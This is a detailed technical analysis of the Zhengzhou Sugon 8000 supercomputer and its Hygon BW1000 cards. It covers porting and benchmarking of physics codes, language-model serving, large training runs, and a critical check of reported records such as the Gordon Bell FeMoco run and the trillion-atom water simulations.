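Ranking the machines by memory bandwidth would give yet another order. At 1.8 terabytes per second each, 100,000 BW1000s have a combined bandwidth of 180 petabytes per second, almost the same as LineShine's processors. Zhengzhou could therefore rank high on HPCG. But El Capitan has about 240 petabytes per second and still scored below LineShine, so bandwidth alone doesn't determine the score.

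Solstice is hard to rank because it is still a plan. NVIDIA (2025) announced it that October with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, along with Equinox, which would have 10,000. NVIDIA called Solstice's size "record-breaking", although Colossus had reached it a year earlier, also with NVIDIA chips. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* reported that Equinox would come first and that Solstice had no completion date. The Energy Department has since opened another machine, Lux, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, describes it as the first for the Genesis Mission, the American government's AI-for-science programme.

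HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives Solstice and Equinox a combined 2,200 exaFLOPS of "AI performance". That is 20 petaFLOPS per card, Blackwell's rating for four-bit numbers and sparse matrices, so the apparent thousandfold lead over LineShine's 2.2 exaFLOPS is misleading. The cards are about eight times slower in dense BF16, which is why the table lists Solstice at 250 exaFLOPS.

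Solstice's FP64 cell is empty for a different reason. An early Blackwell card delivers about 40 teraFLOPS in FP64, but the later Blackwell Ultra delivers little more than one, because NVIDIA used the chip space for lower-precision formats. Depending on the version, Solstice's FP64 peak could be higher than Zhengzhou's or only a small fraction of it.

Figures for company clusters are often no better documented than Zhengzhou's. Tom's Hardware reports that Colossus, which has grown since 2024, is "believed" to have a peak of 497.9 exaFLOPS, but doesn't give the number format. Even 200,000 H100s would supply only about 198 exaFLOPS in dense BF16, so the larger figure must reflect newer cards, a lower-precision number format or both. Microsoft is unusual in having submitted Eagle to the TOP500.

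## Tests by researchers who ported their own programs

Zhengzhou has no ranked result, so the best speed measurements come from scientists who ported their own programs to its cards. Fan and colleagues ported FBPIC, a plasma-physics program, and ran it on up to eight cards. That is a tiny part of the machine, but the test is close to what an ordinary research group would experience there.

### What FBPIC calculates

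FBPIC simulates how a laser can accelerate particles. A short, intense pulse passes through a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their atoms, and pushes the electrons aside. They swing back behind the pulse and leave a wake with a very strong electric field. Electrons that ride this wake can gain as much energy in a few centimetres as a conventional accelerator gives them over tens of metres.

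The program stores the electric and magnetic fields on a grid and follows a large number of particles, each of which stands for many real electrons. Every step has up to five stages:

1. Read the fields at each particle's position.
2. Move each particle accordingly.
3. Add each particle's charge and current to the nearby grid points.
4. Calculate the new fields.
5. If several cards share the job, exchange data along the edges of their parts of the grid.

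The particles are easy to move in parallel because each one moves independently. Adding up their charges is harder because many particles may add charge to the same grid point at once, and those additions have to happen one after another.

The wake is nearly symmetrical around the laser's path, so FBPIC needs only a two-dimensional grid, with length and radius as its axes, plus a few patterns that describe how the fields vary around the laser's path. The largest grid in the single-card tests had 2,452 by 512 points.

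### Why it wouldn't run, and the rewrite

FBPIC's developers wrote it in Python, which is convenient but slow. For the heavy calculations they used Numba, a tool that translates Python functions into fast code while the program runs. On graphics cards, FBPIC's Numba code works only with CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface. Numba once supported AMD-style cards too, but its developers stopped maintaining that support as of version 0.54. In an experimental attempt to run FBPIC on an AMD card through a newer add-on, some functions were missing and the speed was disappointing.

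HIP offered a way around this because it closely resembles CUDA. In both, a programmer writes a "kernel", a function that thousands of threads on the card run at once, each on its own piece of the data. The C++ code inside a kernel can be identical in both. Many commands that manage the card differ only in name, such as `cudaMalloc` and `hipMalloc`, which reserve memory.

Fan and colleagues rewrote the performance-critical kernels using only C++ features that both systems accept. CuPy, a Python library for calculations on GPUs, compiles each kernel for the GPU in use when the program first needs it, then stores the result for later. The rest of FBPIC stayed in Python, so physicists can keep their input files with few or no changes.

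### Checking the answers

A faulty port can produce wrong results that look physically plausible, so Fan and colleagues began with a weak laser pulse, for which theory gives a formula for the fields. FBPIC's standard test allows the field along the laser's path to be wrong by up to 8% of its peak. The original program on an NVIDIA V100 was off by 7.408%, the new version on the same card by 7.409%, and the new version on the BW1000 by 7.410%. Nearly all of the error therefore comes from the simulation itself and would appear on any card.

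They then simulated an intense pulse and compared the new version's results with the original program's. With the rewritten kernels, the laser field differed from the original by 5.2 parts in 10,000 on the V100 and 4.9 on the Chinese BW1000, so switching cards did not increase the difference. Small differences like these are normal because compilers arrange the arithmetic differently, which changes the rounding.

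Both tests ended within 1,750 steps. The results are good evidence that the BW1000 calculates correctly in runs that short, but they provide little evidence about errors that build up slowly over longer runs.

### One card against a V100

The table gives the average time per step in milliseconds. The last column compares the two cards on the same version of the program.

| Grid points | Original, V100 | New version, V100 | New version, BW1000 | BW1000's advantage |
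|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,452 × 512 | 216 | 164 | 112 | 1.46 |
| 1,226 × 512 | 157 | 109 | 90 | 1.21 |
| 1,226 × 256 | 80 | 52 | 50 | 1.04 |

The rewrite also made FBPIC faster on NVIDIA's V100. Comparing the rewritten program on the BW1000 with the original on the V100 gives a speedup of 1.93 on the largest grid, but that figure includes the gain from better code.

The BW1000's measured advantage is well below its advantage in specifications, which is 4.3 times in peak FP64 performance and 2 times in memory bandwidth. A 4.3-fold speedup was never realistic, because FBPIC does fairly little arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory.

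Tests on NVIDIA's own cards show that peak speed can be a poor guide to running time. The B300 has less than a twentieth of the H200's FP64 peak, yet *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) reports that LAMMPS, a widely used program for simulating atoms, ran only 2.6 to 2.7 times slower on the B300 in double precision. Quantum ESPRESSO, which calculates the behaviour of electrons, depends much more on FP64 arithmetic. Its main kernel ran 16 times slower on the B300 than on the B200, a related card that kept its FP64 circuits.

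Memory bandwidth can't fully explain the FBPIC times either, since the BW1000's advantage changes with the shape of the grid. Doubling the length from 1,226 to 2,452 points added 22 milliseconds per step on the BW1000 and 55 on the V100, so the BW1000 did the extra work 2.5 times as fast. Doubling the radius from 256 to 512 points added 40 and 57 milliseconds, so it did that work only 1.4 times as fast. The BW1000 seems relatively slow at some of the work that grows with the radius, likely one of the mathematical transforms in the field calculation, whose work quadruples when the radius doubles. If so, the BW1000's advantage would exceed 1.46 on a longer grid, and a faster routine for that transform might help on every grid.

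Tuning also had a large effect. Programmers launch threads in blocks and choose the size of each block. The BW1000 executes threads in groups of 64, whereas NVIDIA's cards use groups of 32, so a block size that works well on one card may work poorly on the other. Fan and colleagues tried a range of block sizes and shapes for 11 kernels. The choice hardly affected the speed of some kernels, but one took 3.49 times as long with the worst setting as with the best. The best settings cut the time per step of a large simulation from 149 milliseconds to 113.

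At 149 milliseconds, the BW1000 would have beaten the V100 by only about 10% on the largest grid. The researchers describe no similar search on the V100, so the comparison may overstate the BW1000's relative performance a little. It may also understate it, since programmers have had years to learn what works on NVIDIA's cards. In this program, one BW1000 is somewhat faster than a 2017 NVIDIA card, but a program with more regular memory access could give a very different result.

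### From one card to eight

Fan and colleagues next divided the grid lengthwise into slices, one per card. They ran tests with a fixed problem size (strong scaling) and with a problem that grew with the number of cards (weak scaling).

| Cards | Servers | Fixed problem, ms per step | Efficiency | Growing problem, ms per step | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 177 | 100% | 45 | 100% |
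| 2 | 1 | 122 | 72% | 60 | 74% |
| 4 | 1 | 94 | 47% | 65 | 68% |
| 8 | 2 | 187.7 | 11.8% | 125.3 | 35.5% |

On one card, the fixed problem took longer than the 112 milliseconds measured earlier on almost the same grid, probably because the program needs different settings when it divides the work.

The largest losses came when the second server was added. In the test with a growing problem, the last four cards raised total throughput only from 2.72 to 2.84 times that of one card.

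To find the cause, the researchers used mpiP, a tool that records how long each process spends in MPI, the standard library through which parallel programs exchange data. With the problem size fixed, the average time in MPI rose from 31 seconds on two cards to 94 on eight, or from 20% of the run to 53%. About 53 gigabytes crossed each boundary between neighbouring slices during the run, however many cards were used. Adding cards therefore reduced how much each one calculated between exchanges, but not how much it sent to each neighbour.

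That explains the losses inside one server but not all of the jump at eight cards, and the profile can't show what caused the rest. When a process waits in MPI for its neighbour's data, mpiP counts the time the same way whether the data is crossing the network or the neighbour is still calculating. On eight cards, some processes spent 25% of their time in MPI and others 68%, with a consistent difference between the two servers. A slow connection could cause this pattern, but so could a poor assignment of processes to cards or one server calculating more slowly than the other.

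A rough calculation suggests that the network's raw speed isn't the main problem. If the profiled runs had the same 520 steps as the timed ones, each boundary carried about 100 megabytes per step. At 400 gigabits per second, the speed of scaleFabric's adapters, that transfer takes about two milliseconds, but a step took 94 milliseconds longer on eight cards than on four. Even at a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take about 20 milliseconds, or about a fifth of the difference.

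The more likely cause is therefore waiting, or data taking a slow route through the servers' main memory. Repeating the two-card test with the cards in separate servers would help locate the problem. If the time per step jumps, the problem is the connection between servers or the software that manages it.

The profile also includes start-up. For the growing problem on eight cards, mpiP recorded an average of 130 seconds in MPI, but 520 steps at 125 milliseconds each take only 65 seconds. Some of the recorded waiting therefore probably came from outside the timed steps.

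### Why this doesn't predict a 10,000-card run

The fixed problem fits on one card, which finishes a step in less than a fifth of a second. Split across eight cards, the calculation would ideally take 22 milliseconds, so a delay of more than a few milliseconds greatly reduces efficiency. Nobody would run such a small problem on thousands of cards. A program for large runs gives each card far more work, usually divides the grid in several directions so that each piece has less boundary relative to its size, and does much of the communication while the cards are calculating.

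*Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (Sun, 2026) describes a program in which each process updates the edge of its region first, sends that data off, and calculates the interior while the messages travel. (Sun is a particle physicist at the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing, not the engineer of the same name at the Zhengzhou node.) On LineShine, the Shenzhen machine, the program kept 94% of its efficiency when it went from 16 nodes to 128, partly because the smaller regions fitted better into fast memory. At 512 nodes the regions were so small that calculating the interior took less time than sending the messages, and efficiency fell to 51%.

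This happened on another machine with a different network, so it isn't evidence that Zhengzhou scales well, but it does show how much scaling depends on the program and the size of the problem. Large runs could also scale worse than FBPIC did on eight cards, because using thousands of cards adds problems such as frequent faults and network congestion.

Many users don't need to split one simulation across several cards. Accelerator physicists often run the same simulation many times with different laser and plasma settings, and they can give each run its own card. Four cards then do four times the work of one, instead of 1.88 times.

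### A second physics program on the BW1000

Sun also ran the program on a single BW1000 at an unnamed site. The program simulates the kind of force that binds quarks, on a four-dimensional grid of space and time. Each link between grid points holds an $N$ by $N$ matrix of complex numbers, where $N$ is 3 for the force found in nature. Physicists also study larger values of $N$ because the theory becomes simpler in some ways as $N$ grows.

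The program uses Kokkos, a C++ library that lets programmers write a calculation once and compile it for many kinds of processor. Sun changed only the build options to run it on the BW1000. All the calculations were in FP64. For $N$ of 4 or more, the BW1000 took between 1.3 and 2.6 times as long as an NVIDIA A100, a card from 2020. The BW1000 was faster than a recent laptop card, the RTX 5060, at every size.

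This result is less favourable to the BW1000 than the FBPIC times, because the BW1000's listed FP64 peak is about three times the A100's 9.7 teraFLOPS and its memory is slightly faster. Low arithmetic per number is also a weaker explanation here, since the program mostly multiplies matrices, and larger matrices should favour the card with more arithmetic units.

This is probably because each thread handles whole matrices, and large ones don't fit in its registers, the small, very fast memory beside the arithmetic units. The card then has to keep fewer threads active or move numbers back and forth to slower memory. Sun attributes the A100's slowdown at large $N$ to this, and it may well affect the BW1000 more.

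LineShine's LX2 processor was faster than either card on the large matrices. At $N=15$ it took 2.6 seconds for each round of updates, compared with roughly six for the A100 and ten for Hygon's BW1000. The LX2 has about twice the BW1000's FP64 peak and memory bandwidth but was nearly four times as fast. However, Sun had written special code to use the LX2's wide arithmetic units and did no comparable work for the BW1000.

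The two physics tests gave fairly similar results. With little or no tuning, the BW1000 performed somewhere between a V100 and an A100, far below what its FP64 rating would suggest. Two programs are too few to show how close a well-tuned program could come to that rating.

### Language models on Hygon cards

The most detailed language-model measurements are for an older card, the K100 AI. In *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators*, Chen, Mi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to get DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, running on this card. The agent started from a version of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, that the manufacturer had adapted for the BW1000. It read code and error messages, wrote and tested changes, and then looked for the slowest parts.

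| | First working version | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One request, 128,000-token context: wait for first token | 187 s | 140 s |
| The same: time per further token | 113 ms | 43 ms |
| Eight requests, 32,000-token context: wait for first token | 268 s | 204 s |
| The same: time per further token | 196 ms | 109 ms |

After tuning, a single user would get about 23 tokens per second, faster than most people read. The wait of more than two minutes before the first token would make conversation unpleasant, though it would matter less for analysing documents overnight. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of cards in these tests, so the speed per card can't be calculated.

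With the same card and model, software changes made the system produce tokens up to 2.65 times as fast, a bigger gain than many new generations of hardware bring. However, the baseline was only the first version that gave correct answers, so some of the improvement was probably easy to find.

*Opt4GPTQ* (2025), an earlier project, reports similar trouble, with low throughput and long delays when Hygon cards run language models with four-bit parameters. It adapts vLLM, another program for serving models, to the hardware.

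Results for the BW1000 itself are harder to find. *SPLASH* (2026) includes curves for a language model on BW1000 cards, but they come from a theoretical model of delay, not measurements. Each set of curves also has its own scale, so readers can't use them to compare the BW1000 with NVIDIA's H200.

### What porting costs a research group

How much work a port takes depends mostly on how the program was written. A program in Kokkos may need only new build options. Portability slowed Sun's program slightly on NVIDIA's hardware, where it reached 90–93% of the speed of a hand-written CUDA version on most grids of practical size. A program in plain CUDA needs to be translated into HIP, and much of that work is mechanical. FBPIC was harder to port because it depended on a tool that had no maintained version for such cards, so the researchers had to rewrite FBPIC's core.

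A ported program may need further tuning to run fast. *Bridging the Vendor Gap* (2026), on a data-analysis library for particle physics, found that a direct translation of a well-tuned CUDA kernel could run five to ten times slower on AMD cards. The programmers closed the gap by restructuring the kernels, for example by splitting large ones and fetching data in bigger pieces. Hygon's cards are different hardware but take the same kind of code as AMD's, so a group that only translated its program might wrongly conclude that the Hygon card was slow.

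Fan and colleagues also tried to speed up the program with a new way of sorting particles that moves much less data. It took about as long as the old method because the program then had to look up each particle through an index.

Ready-made libraries can be slow too. *HipKittens* (2025) reports that PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks, reached 259 teraFLOPS on AMD's MI355X in one important operation for training language models. That is roughly a tenth of the card's rated speed. AMD has far more outside programmers than Hygon, so Hygon's users are likely to see similar gaps.

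Errors in training are especially troublesome. A neural network learns from gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. A wrong gradient can make the model learn badly without crashing the program, so researchers may blame their data or design. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* describes several operations on the K100 AI that gave inaccurate results or couldn't calculate gradients at all. The team patched these one by one, checked the gradients through the whole model, and rewrote some slow parts.

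Sugon's engineers helped with that work. A company training a showcase model on 224 cards can probably get such help, but a doctoral student with 200 free card-hours may not. None of these projects reports how many months of work its port took, so the cost in salaries is unknown.

HIP still makes Hygon's cards easier to adopt than some Chinese alternatives. Huawei's Ascend accelerators use their own software system, and *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes moving two CUDA-based projects to them as "far from a recompile". The problems it reports came from Huawei's compiler, libraries and add-ons and had little to do with the particular models.

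A port also has to be kept up to date. FBPIC's main developers will keep changing the original, and someone has to carry those changes over to the HIP version. Sun's code is public, but Fan and colleagues placed theirs under an embargo when they published, so for now nobody else can help maintain it, use it or repeat the tests.

AI agents should reduce the work of porting, since much of it is reading error messages, trying changes and measuring again. The K100 AI project is an early example. Its agent still needed the manufacturer's adapted software as a starting point, and the researchers needed trustworthy reference results to check that a fast program was also correct.

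## Large scientific runs reported on the machine

Outside researchers' tests used at most eight cards. Evidence about tens of thousands of cards comes from large scientific runs, most of which have appeared only in press reports. The best-documented run appears in an April 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues, which does not mention Zhengzhou. They present MatRIS-MoE, a learned model of the forces between atoms, and Janus, the software they wrote to train it on two very large Chinese computers.

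### How Janus trains MatRIS-MoE

Like other learned force models, MatRIS-MoE gets each force $F$ from the slope of a predicted energy $E$, so correcting a force means differentiating twice. When the training program adjusts a parameter $\theta$, the squared error in one force changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\left(F - F_{\text{ref}}\right)^2 = -2\left(F - F_{\text{ref}}\right)\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial \theta\,\partial X},$$

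where $X$ is the atom's position and $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the force from a quantum calculation.

A spring is the simplest case. Its energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta X^2$, where $\theta$ is the stiffness and $X$ is the stretch, so its force is $-\theta X$. Suppose the stretch is 0.1 and the correct force is −0.5. With a stiffness of 4, the model predicts −0.4. The second derivative of the energy with respect to $X$ and $\theta$ is $X$, or 0.1, so each extra unit of stiffness changes the force by −0.1, and the stiffness should rise to 5.

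Each training step takes four passes through the network, which has billions of parameters. The first pass calculates the energy, and the second calculates the forces. The last two trace the force errors and the energy errors back to the parameters. Software for training language models is built for first derivatives only, so Zhou and colleagues couldn't use it to split this work among cards.

"MoE" stands for mixture of experts. The network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and an atom's chemical element determines which of them process it. The largest version uses 16 of 72 experts for each element, so only 2.89 billion of its 11.5 billion parameters are active at once.

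Janus divides the parameters, the atoms and the experts among groups of eight cards. Since the elements are known before a step begins, Janus can calculate how much work each expert will get. It assigns the experts in order, starting with the busiest, each to the card with the least work so far. Eight groups share each batch of structures, so 45,056 cards form 704 sets of 64, which combine their corrections at the end of every step.

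The network between servers is a bottleneck. Each server has eight cards and four connections of 400 gigabits per second, or only 25 gigabytes per second for each card. Janus halves the traffic between experts by sending numbers in FP16 and converting them back to FP32 on arrival. It also starts sending some corrections while still updating other parameters. Together with faster code for the main calculations, these changes cut a training step from 7.71 seconds to 2.66.

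### What the training runs achieved

One of the two computers was LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that leads the TOP500. The other appears in the paper as CNIS, short for "China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer". These results are for the largest version of the model, with speeds in FP32 exaFLOPS.

| | CNIS | LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| Processors used | 45,056 cards | 40,960 processors |
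| Theoretical peak | 2.95 | 4.94 |
| Speed during training | 1.05 (35.5%) | 1.20 (24.4%) |
| Speed including start-up | 0.76 (25.8%) | 1.03 (21.0%) |
| Weak-scaling efficiency | 93.8% | 90.3% |
| Strong-scaling efficiency | 53.9% | 50.6% |

The CNIS speeds are consistent with one another. A thousand training steps took 2,974 billion billion operations, or about 47 minutes at 1.05 exaFLOPS. Including the 18-minute start-up lowers the average to 0.76 exaFLOPS, which matches the paper's figure.

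The scaling percentages fit the reported speeds only if the smallest run used about 6,144 cards, so they don't count any losses below that size. The strong-scaling result, for which the problem size was fixed, may also overstate the efficiency. Between the smallest and largest runs, operations per second rose fourfold, but the "edges" (links between neighbouring atoms) processed per second only doubled, from 0.80 million to 1.63 million. Measured by edges, which are closer to training progress, the efficiency is about 28%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but dividing the atoms into smaller groups may have made the cards repeat some calculations.

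Zhou and colleagues fully trained only the smallest model, with 1.09 billion parameters, and used the two larger ones to measure speed. The claim that Janus cuts training "from weeks to hours" is therefore a projection for the larger models. The paper's figures for training time are also inconsistent. If 1,000 steps cover 30 million structures, as it states in one place, a single pass through all 473 million would take about 12 hours. Elsewhere it gives the largest batch on CNIS as about 4,000 structures per step, which would make one pass take nearly four days.

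The "weeks" probably refer to UMA, a Meta model that took 21 days to train on 256 NVIDIA H200s. Zhou and colleagues report that their throughput on CNIS was 2,796 times UMA's, but they calculate throughput by multiplying structures per day by active parameters. MatRIS-MoE has 58 times as many active parameters as UMA, so it processed only about 48 times as many structures per day, on 176 times as many accelerators.

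The small model predicts the relative energies of different forms of ice with an error of 2.47 kilojoules per mole, compared with 6.70 for UMA, and it is slightly more accurate on badly distorted molecules. On one test of reactions at catalyst surfaces, its error is twice UMA's. Chemists could use a model like this to look for new battery materials or catalysts. The paper's examples, such as a simulation of aspirin, are checks against known results, and none presents a new material or reaction.

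### Why CNIS is probably the Zhengzhou machine

Zhou and colleagues don't say where CNIS is, so identifying it with the Zhengzhou machine is an inference, but the evidence is strong.

The CNIS cards closely match the BW1000 that Fan and colleagues tested on Sugon 8000. Both have 64 gigabytes of HBM2e memory with a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second. The FP64 peak is 32.7 teraFLOPS for the CNIS cards and 30 for the BW1000, a gap that rounding or a different clock speed could explain. Fan and colleagues give no FP32 figure for the BW1000, but cards of this type usually run twice as fast in FP32 as in FP64, which would make it about 60 teraFLOPS, compared with 65.5 for the CNIS cards. Both machines also use AMD-style software and an InfiniBand-like network.

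The paper's authors also connect it to Sugon 8000. The paper lists one of them, Jingde Bu, as an "independent researcher", but 赵 (2026), in *用上曙光8000之后，这些科学家的心更“野”了*, names 卜景德 (Bu Jingde) as the head of application optimisation for Sugon 8000. Most of the other authors work at the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing, which 师 and 郭 reported in July had used 45,000 cards of Sugon 8000 for an "atomic-level simulation". If they meant this work, that description is slightly wrong, because the cards were training a model, not simulating a material.

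Another paper, which won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, also used a machine called CNIS. In November, 赵 (2026), in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*, reported that China Science Daily had confirmed from Sugon's announcements and public market information that CNIS was Sugon 8000.

Zhou and colleagues call 45,056 cards "the full machine", but Zhengzhou officially had 30,000 cards before 14 April and 60,000 afterwards. They may have run their tests while Sugon was still connecting the second batch, or they may have had access to only part of the system.

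*TokaGLINT* (2026), a paper on simulating fusion reactors, lists the same FP64 speed, memory and eight-card servers for what it calls China's latest heterogeneous supercomputer. If this is the Zhengzhou machine, its 100,000 cards, at 32.7 teraFLOPS each, have an FP64 peak of 3.27 exaFLOPS, slightly above the 3.0 that follows from Fan and colleagues' figure. With eight cards per server, the machine would have about 12,500 servers, which fits 赵's "more than 10,000" nodes. Fan and colleagues report four cards per server, probably because they used only half of each server.

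The FP16 figure matters most for AI. Zhou and colleagues list 470 teraFLOPS per card, within 4% of the 488 implied by Sugon's rating for scaleX. That rating was probably for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, not for an eight-bit format or sparse matrices. The full machine would have a theoretical AI speed of 47 exaFLOPS, equal to that of about 47,500 NVIDIA H100s.

### The Gordon Bell Prize run

On 19 November 2026, at the SC26 conference in Chicago, a ten-person Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award for scientific work on supercomputers. The winning calculation was on the iron–molybdenum cofactor, or FeMoco, a small cluster of atoms that is the working part of an enzyme bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Its electrons affect one another so strongly that the usual approximations fail, and quantum-computing researchers often cite it as a problem that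 may need a quantum computer.

The team worked with a standard simplified model of FeMoco, which has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. An orbital can hold two electrons of opposite spin, so there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to arrange them, too many for any computer to list. The team instead used a neural network that takes one arrangement and returns a number whose square gives the relative probability of that arrangement. Methods of this kind sample likely arrangements, estimate the average energy, and adjust the network to lower it. In quantum mechanics, the true average can't fall below the lowest possible energy, so a lower result is better, apart from sampling error.

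The paper's abstract, as 赵 quotes it, gives the program's speeds on LineShine as 1.456 exaFLOPS in FP64 and 5.626 exaFLOPS in mixed precision. The public figures for Zhengzhou cover scaling instead. 智东西's *中国异构计算何以“顶天立地”？* (2026) reports a weak-scaling efficiency of 94.9% in BF16 from one card to 45,000, and 93.93% in a test on "the whole machine", but doesn't say how many cards that test used.

This test is stricter than the one for MatRIS-MoE because it starts from a single card. However, sampling suits a large machine, because each card can examine its own arrangements and exchange little data with the others. The result is good evidence that 45,000 cards can work on one problem, but a program that needs more communication between cards could perform much worse.

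The Hefei evening newspaper 合肥晚报 reported in *中国科大联合团队获超算大奖* (2026) that the calculation took 105 minutes, about a fifth of the best theoretical estimate for a future quantum computer. It didn't say which of the two machines achieved this time. Because the quantum figure is only a theoretical estimate, a better quantum algorithm could reverse the comparison.

The run was also not the first to solve this model on a classical computer. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) reported a solution in January, with an error small enough for most chemical purposes. In April, *Spin-adapted neural network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons* (2026) applied neural networks to the same 113 electrons. The networks had at most 1.6 million parameters but reached lower energies than an established method that used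 more than a billion. Swayne (2026), in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize*, describes the winning work as the first classical solution "at exascale", and the claim to be first depends on that qualifier.

The January paper also warns that its model isn't a quantitative description of the real cofactor. The model leaves out some orbitals and the surrounding protein, and it holds the atoms still.

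The most promising new science is the team's extension from FeMoco's resting state to its intermediate states during the reaction. Accurate energies for those states could help chemists work out how the enzyme breaks nitrogen's very strong bond. 赵 mentions the extension but gives no energies or reaction steps. CCTV's account, carried in 第一财经's *问鼎戈登·贝尔奖 曙光8000实现超算应用新突破* (2026), also describes the achievement as a new way of calculating. The clearest finding so far is in computing, where this model of FeMoco is no longer a good example of a problem that only a quantum computer can solve. Much of the case for this was already in the January work.

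### A global weather model at 1.5 kilometres

A second program from Zhengzhou was a finalist for the separate Gordon Bell Prize for climate modelling. SD3, from the company 中科天机 (Zhongke Tianji), simulates the whole atmosphere on a grid with 1.5-kilometre spacing. Global forecasts have traditionally used a spacing of around ten kilometres, which is too coarse to show individual storm clouds.

赵 (2026) reports in *国家超算互联网助两项成果夺冠入围2026年戈登·贝尔奖* that SD3 ran on 24,576 cards and simulated up to 205.7 days of weather per day of computing. At that speed, a ten-day forecast would take about 70 minutes, which is fast enough for daily use. Simulating a century of climate would take nearly six months, which is still slow for long climate studies.

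This is one of the more useful results because it includes the number of cards, the resolution and the speed. 赵 also writes that SD3 beat leading European and American models on several key measures, but doesn't name them. Simulation speed doesn't show forecast accuracy, which can be established only by comparing forecasts with observed weather over many months.

### The water simulation and "10,000 times larger"

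In July, 陈 listed three major applications on the machine: a trillion-atom simulation of water, a simulation of protein folding, and a turbulence simulation with 100 trillion grid cells. 陈 did not name a team or paper for any of them.

The water simulation is the easiest run to trace. The Henan Daily article *当河南算力驱动水分子“集体舞蹈”* (李鹏, 2026) describes a simulation of 41.47 billion atoms of liquid water at the Zhengzhou node in March. It used MatPL, a program from the Chinese company 龙讯旷腾 (Longxun Kuangteng) that calculates the forces between atoms with a learned model. The same partners held the previous record of 29 billion atoms.

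Bu told 赵 (2026), in *国之重器！它“大尺度”支撑起十大世界级科研应用*, that the simulation had grown from an initial 40 billion atoms to 3.6 trillion by October. Bu credited matrix circuits that work in FP64 and FP32, along with joint tuning of the algorithm and the hardware.

The size is plausible. Dividing 3.6 trillion atoms among 90,000 cards puts 40 million on each card, which leaves 1,600 bytes of memory per atom. An atom's position, velocity and force take 72 bytes in FP64, and a list of its neighbours takes a few hundred more. The learned model also needs working memory, but it can process the atoms in batches.

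師 and 郭's figure of "10,000 times" larger is relative to 100 million atoms, the size of a well-known 2020 simulation whose first author, Weile Jia, also helped lead the MatRIS-MoE work. A 2022 simulation had since reached 10 billion atoms by the same general approach, so the 2020 figure was not the latest record. *Making Room for AI* (2026) cites both papers.

| Earlier simulation with learned forces | Atoms | One trillion is larger by | 3.6 trillion is larger by |
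|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 record | 100 million | 10,000 times | 36,000 times |
| 2022 record | 10 billion | 100 times | 360 times |
| MatPL, before March 2026 | 29 billion | 34 times | 124 times |
| MatPL, March 2026 | 41.47 billion | 24 times | 87 times |

The claim of "10,000 times" is therefore correct against a six-year-old baseline. A 24-fold increase in a few months is still remarkable and would have been a fairer figure to print.

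Records differ by simulation method. *100-Billion-Atom Molecular Dynamics Simulation of Acoustic Cavitation in a Simple Liquid* (2026) used Japan's Fugaku to study how sound makes bubbles. Simple liquids need much less computation per atom because the forces come from a short formula. *SMC-AI* (2026) reached four trillion atoms with a Monte Carlo method, which makes random changes and accepts or rejects each one based on how it affects the energy. This method doesn't follow the atoms' motion through time.

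The reports on MatPL don't give the length of time simulated, which matters as much as the number of atoms. Simulations of water usually advance by about a millionth of a billionth of a second per step, so a million steps cover only a billionth of a second. A team can claim a size record after a few dozen steps, which is too short a time for anything interesting to happen in the liquid.

The volume is also small. If all 3.6 trillion atoms were water, they would fill a cube about 3.3 micrometres wide, less than half the width of a red blood cell. That is big enough to study some whole cracks, bubbles and electronic components. *从“算得快”到“算得准又用得上”* (卢, 2026) gives the example of a complete junction in a semiconductor device, which needs about a trillion atoms. No published result from the water runs describes a new property of water.

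### Protein folding "a million times" faster

師 and 郭 also reported that the machine had made protein-folding simulations a million times faster. Neither they nor 陈 named the team, protein or method, or gave the baseline needed to check the figure.

More cards alone can't explain the speedup, because even with perfect scaling, 100,000 cards are only 100,000 times as fast as one. A folding simulation is also hard to divide among cards because each step depends on the one before. A typical simulation of a protein in water has perhaps 100,000 atoms, so on 10,000 cards, each card would handle only ten atoms and spend nearly all its time waiting for the others.

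A change of method could produce a very large speedup. Zhou and colleagues report that their small model is about 1,000 times faster than one accurate quantum method. If researchers then ran 1,000 separate simulations on 1,000 cards, they could describe the total as a million times faster, although each simulation would finish only about 1,000 times sooner. Researchers could also have replaced the simulation with a neural network that predicts the folded shape directly, which would be very fast but wouldn't show how the protein folds.

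In October, He Mujun, who runs Sugon's computing-services company, claimed more broadly in *国家超算互联网十大前沿应用在深发布* (赵, 2026) that speed-ups reach up to three to six orders of magnitude (1,000 to a million times). That range is so wide that it gives a researcher almost no idea of what to expect. The million-fold figure is best treated as marketing until someone publishes the two running times behind it.

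### The turbulence run

The turbulence simulation's 100 trillion cells would barely fit in the machine. The memory of 100,000 cards adds up to 6.4 petabytes, or 64 bytes per cell, which is enough for eight FP64 numbers. A simulation of flowing gas must store at least five per cell: density, energy and three components of momentum. Most programs also keep a second copy while they calculate the next step. A very memory-efficient program could fit the simulation by using FP32 or the servers' ordinary memory, but the claim needs a paper to support it.

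Sugon presented two smaller flow simulations in October. One, by Xi'an Jiaotong University and partners, used 6.774 trillion cells to model the exhaust from several rocket nozzles. Sugon called it the largest known simulation of its kind. Running it on 90,000 cards would leave about 850 bytes of memory per cell, so its size is much easier to believe.

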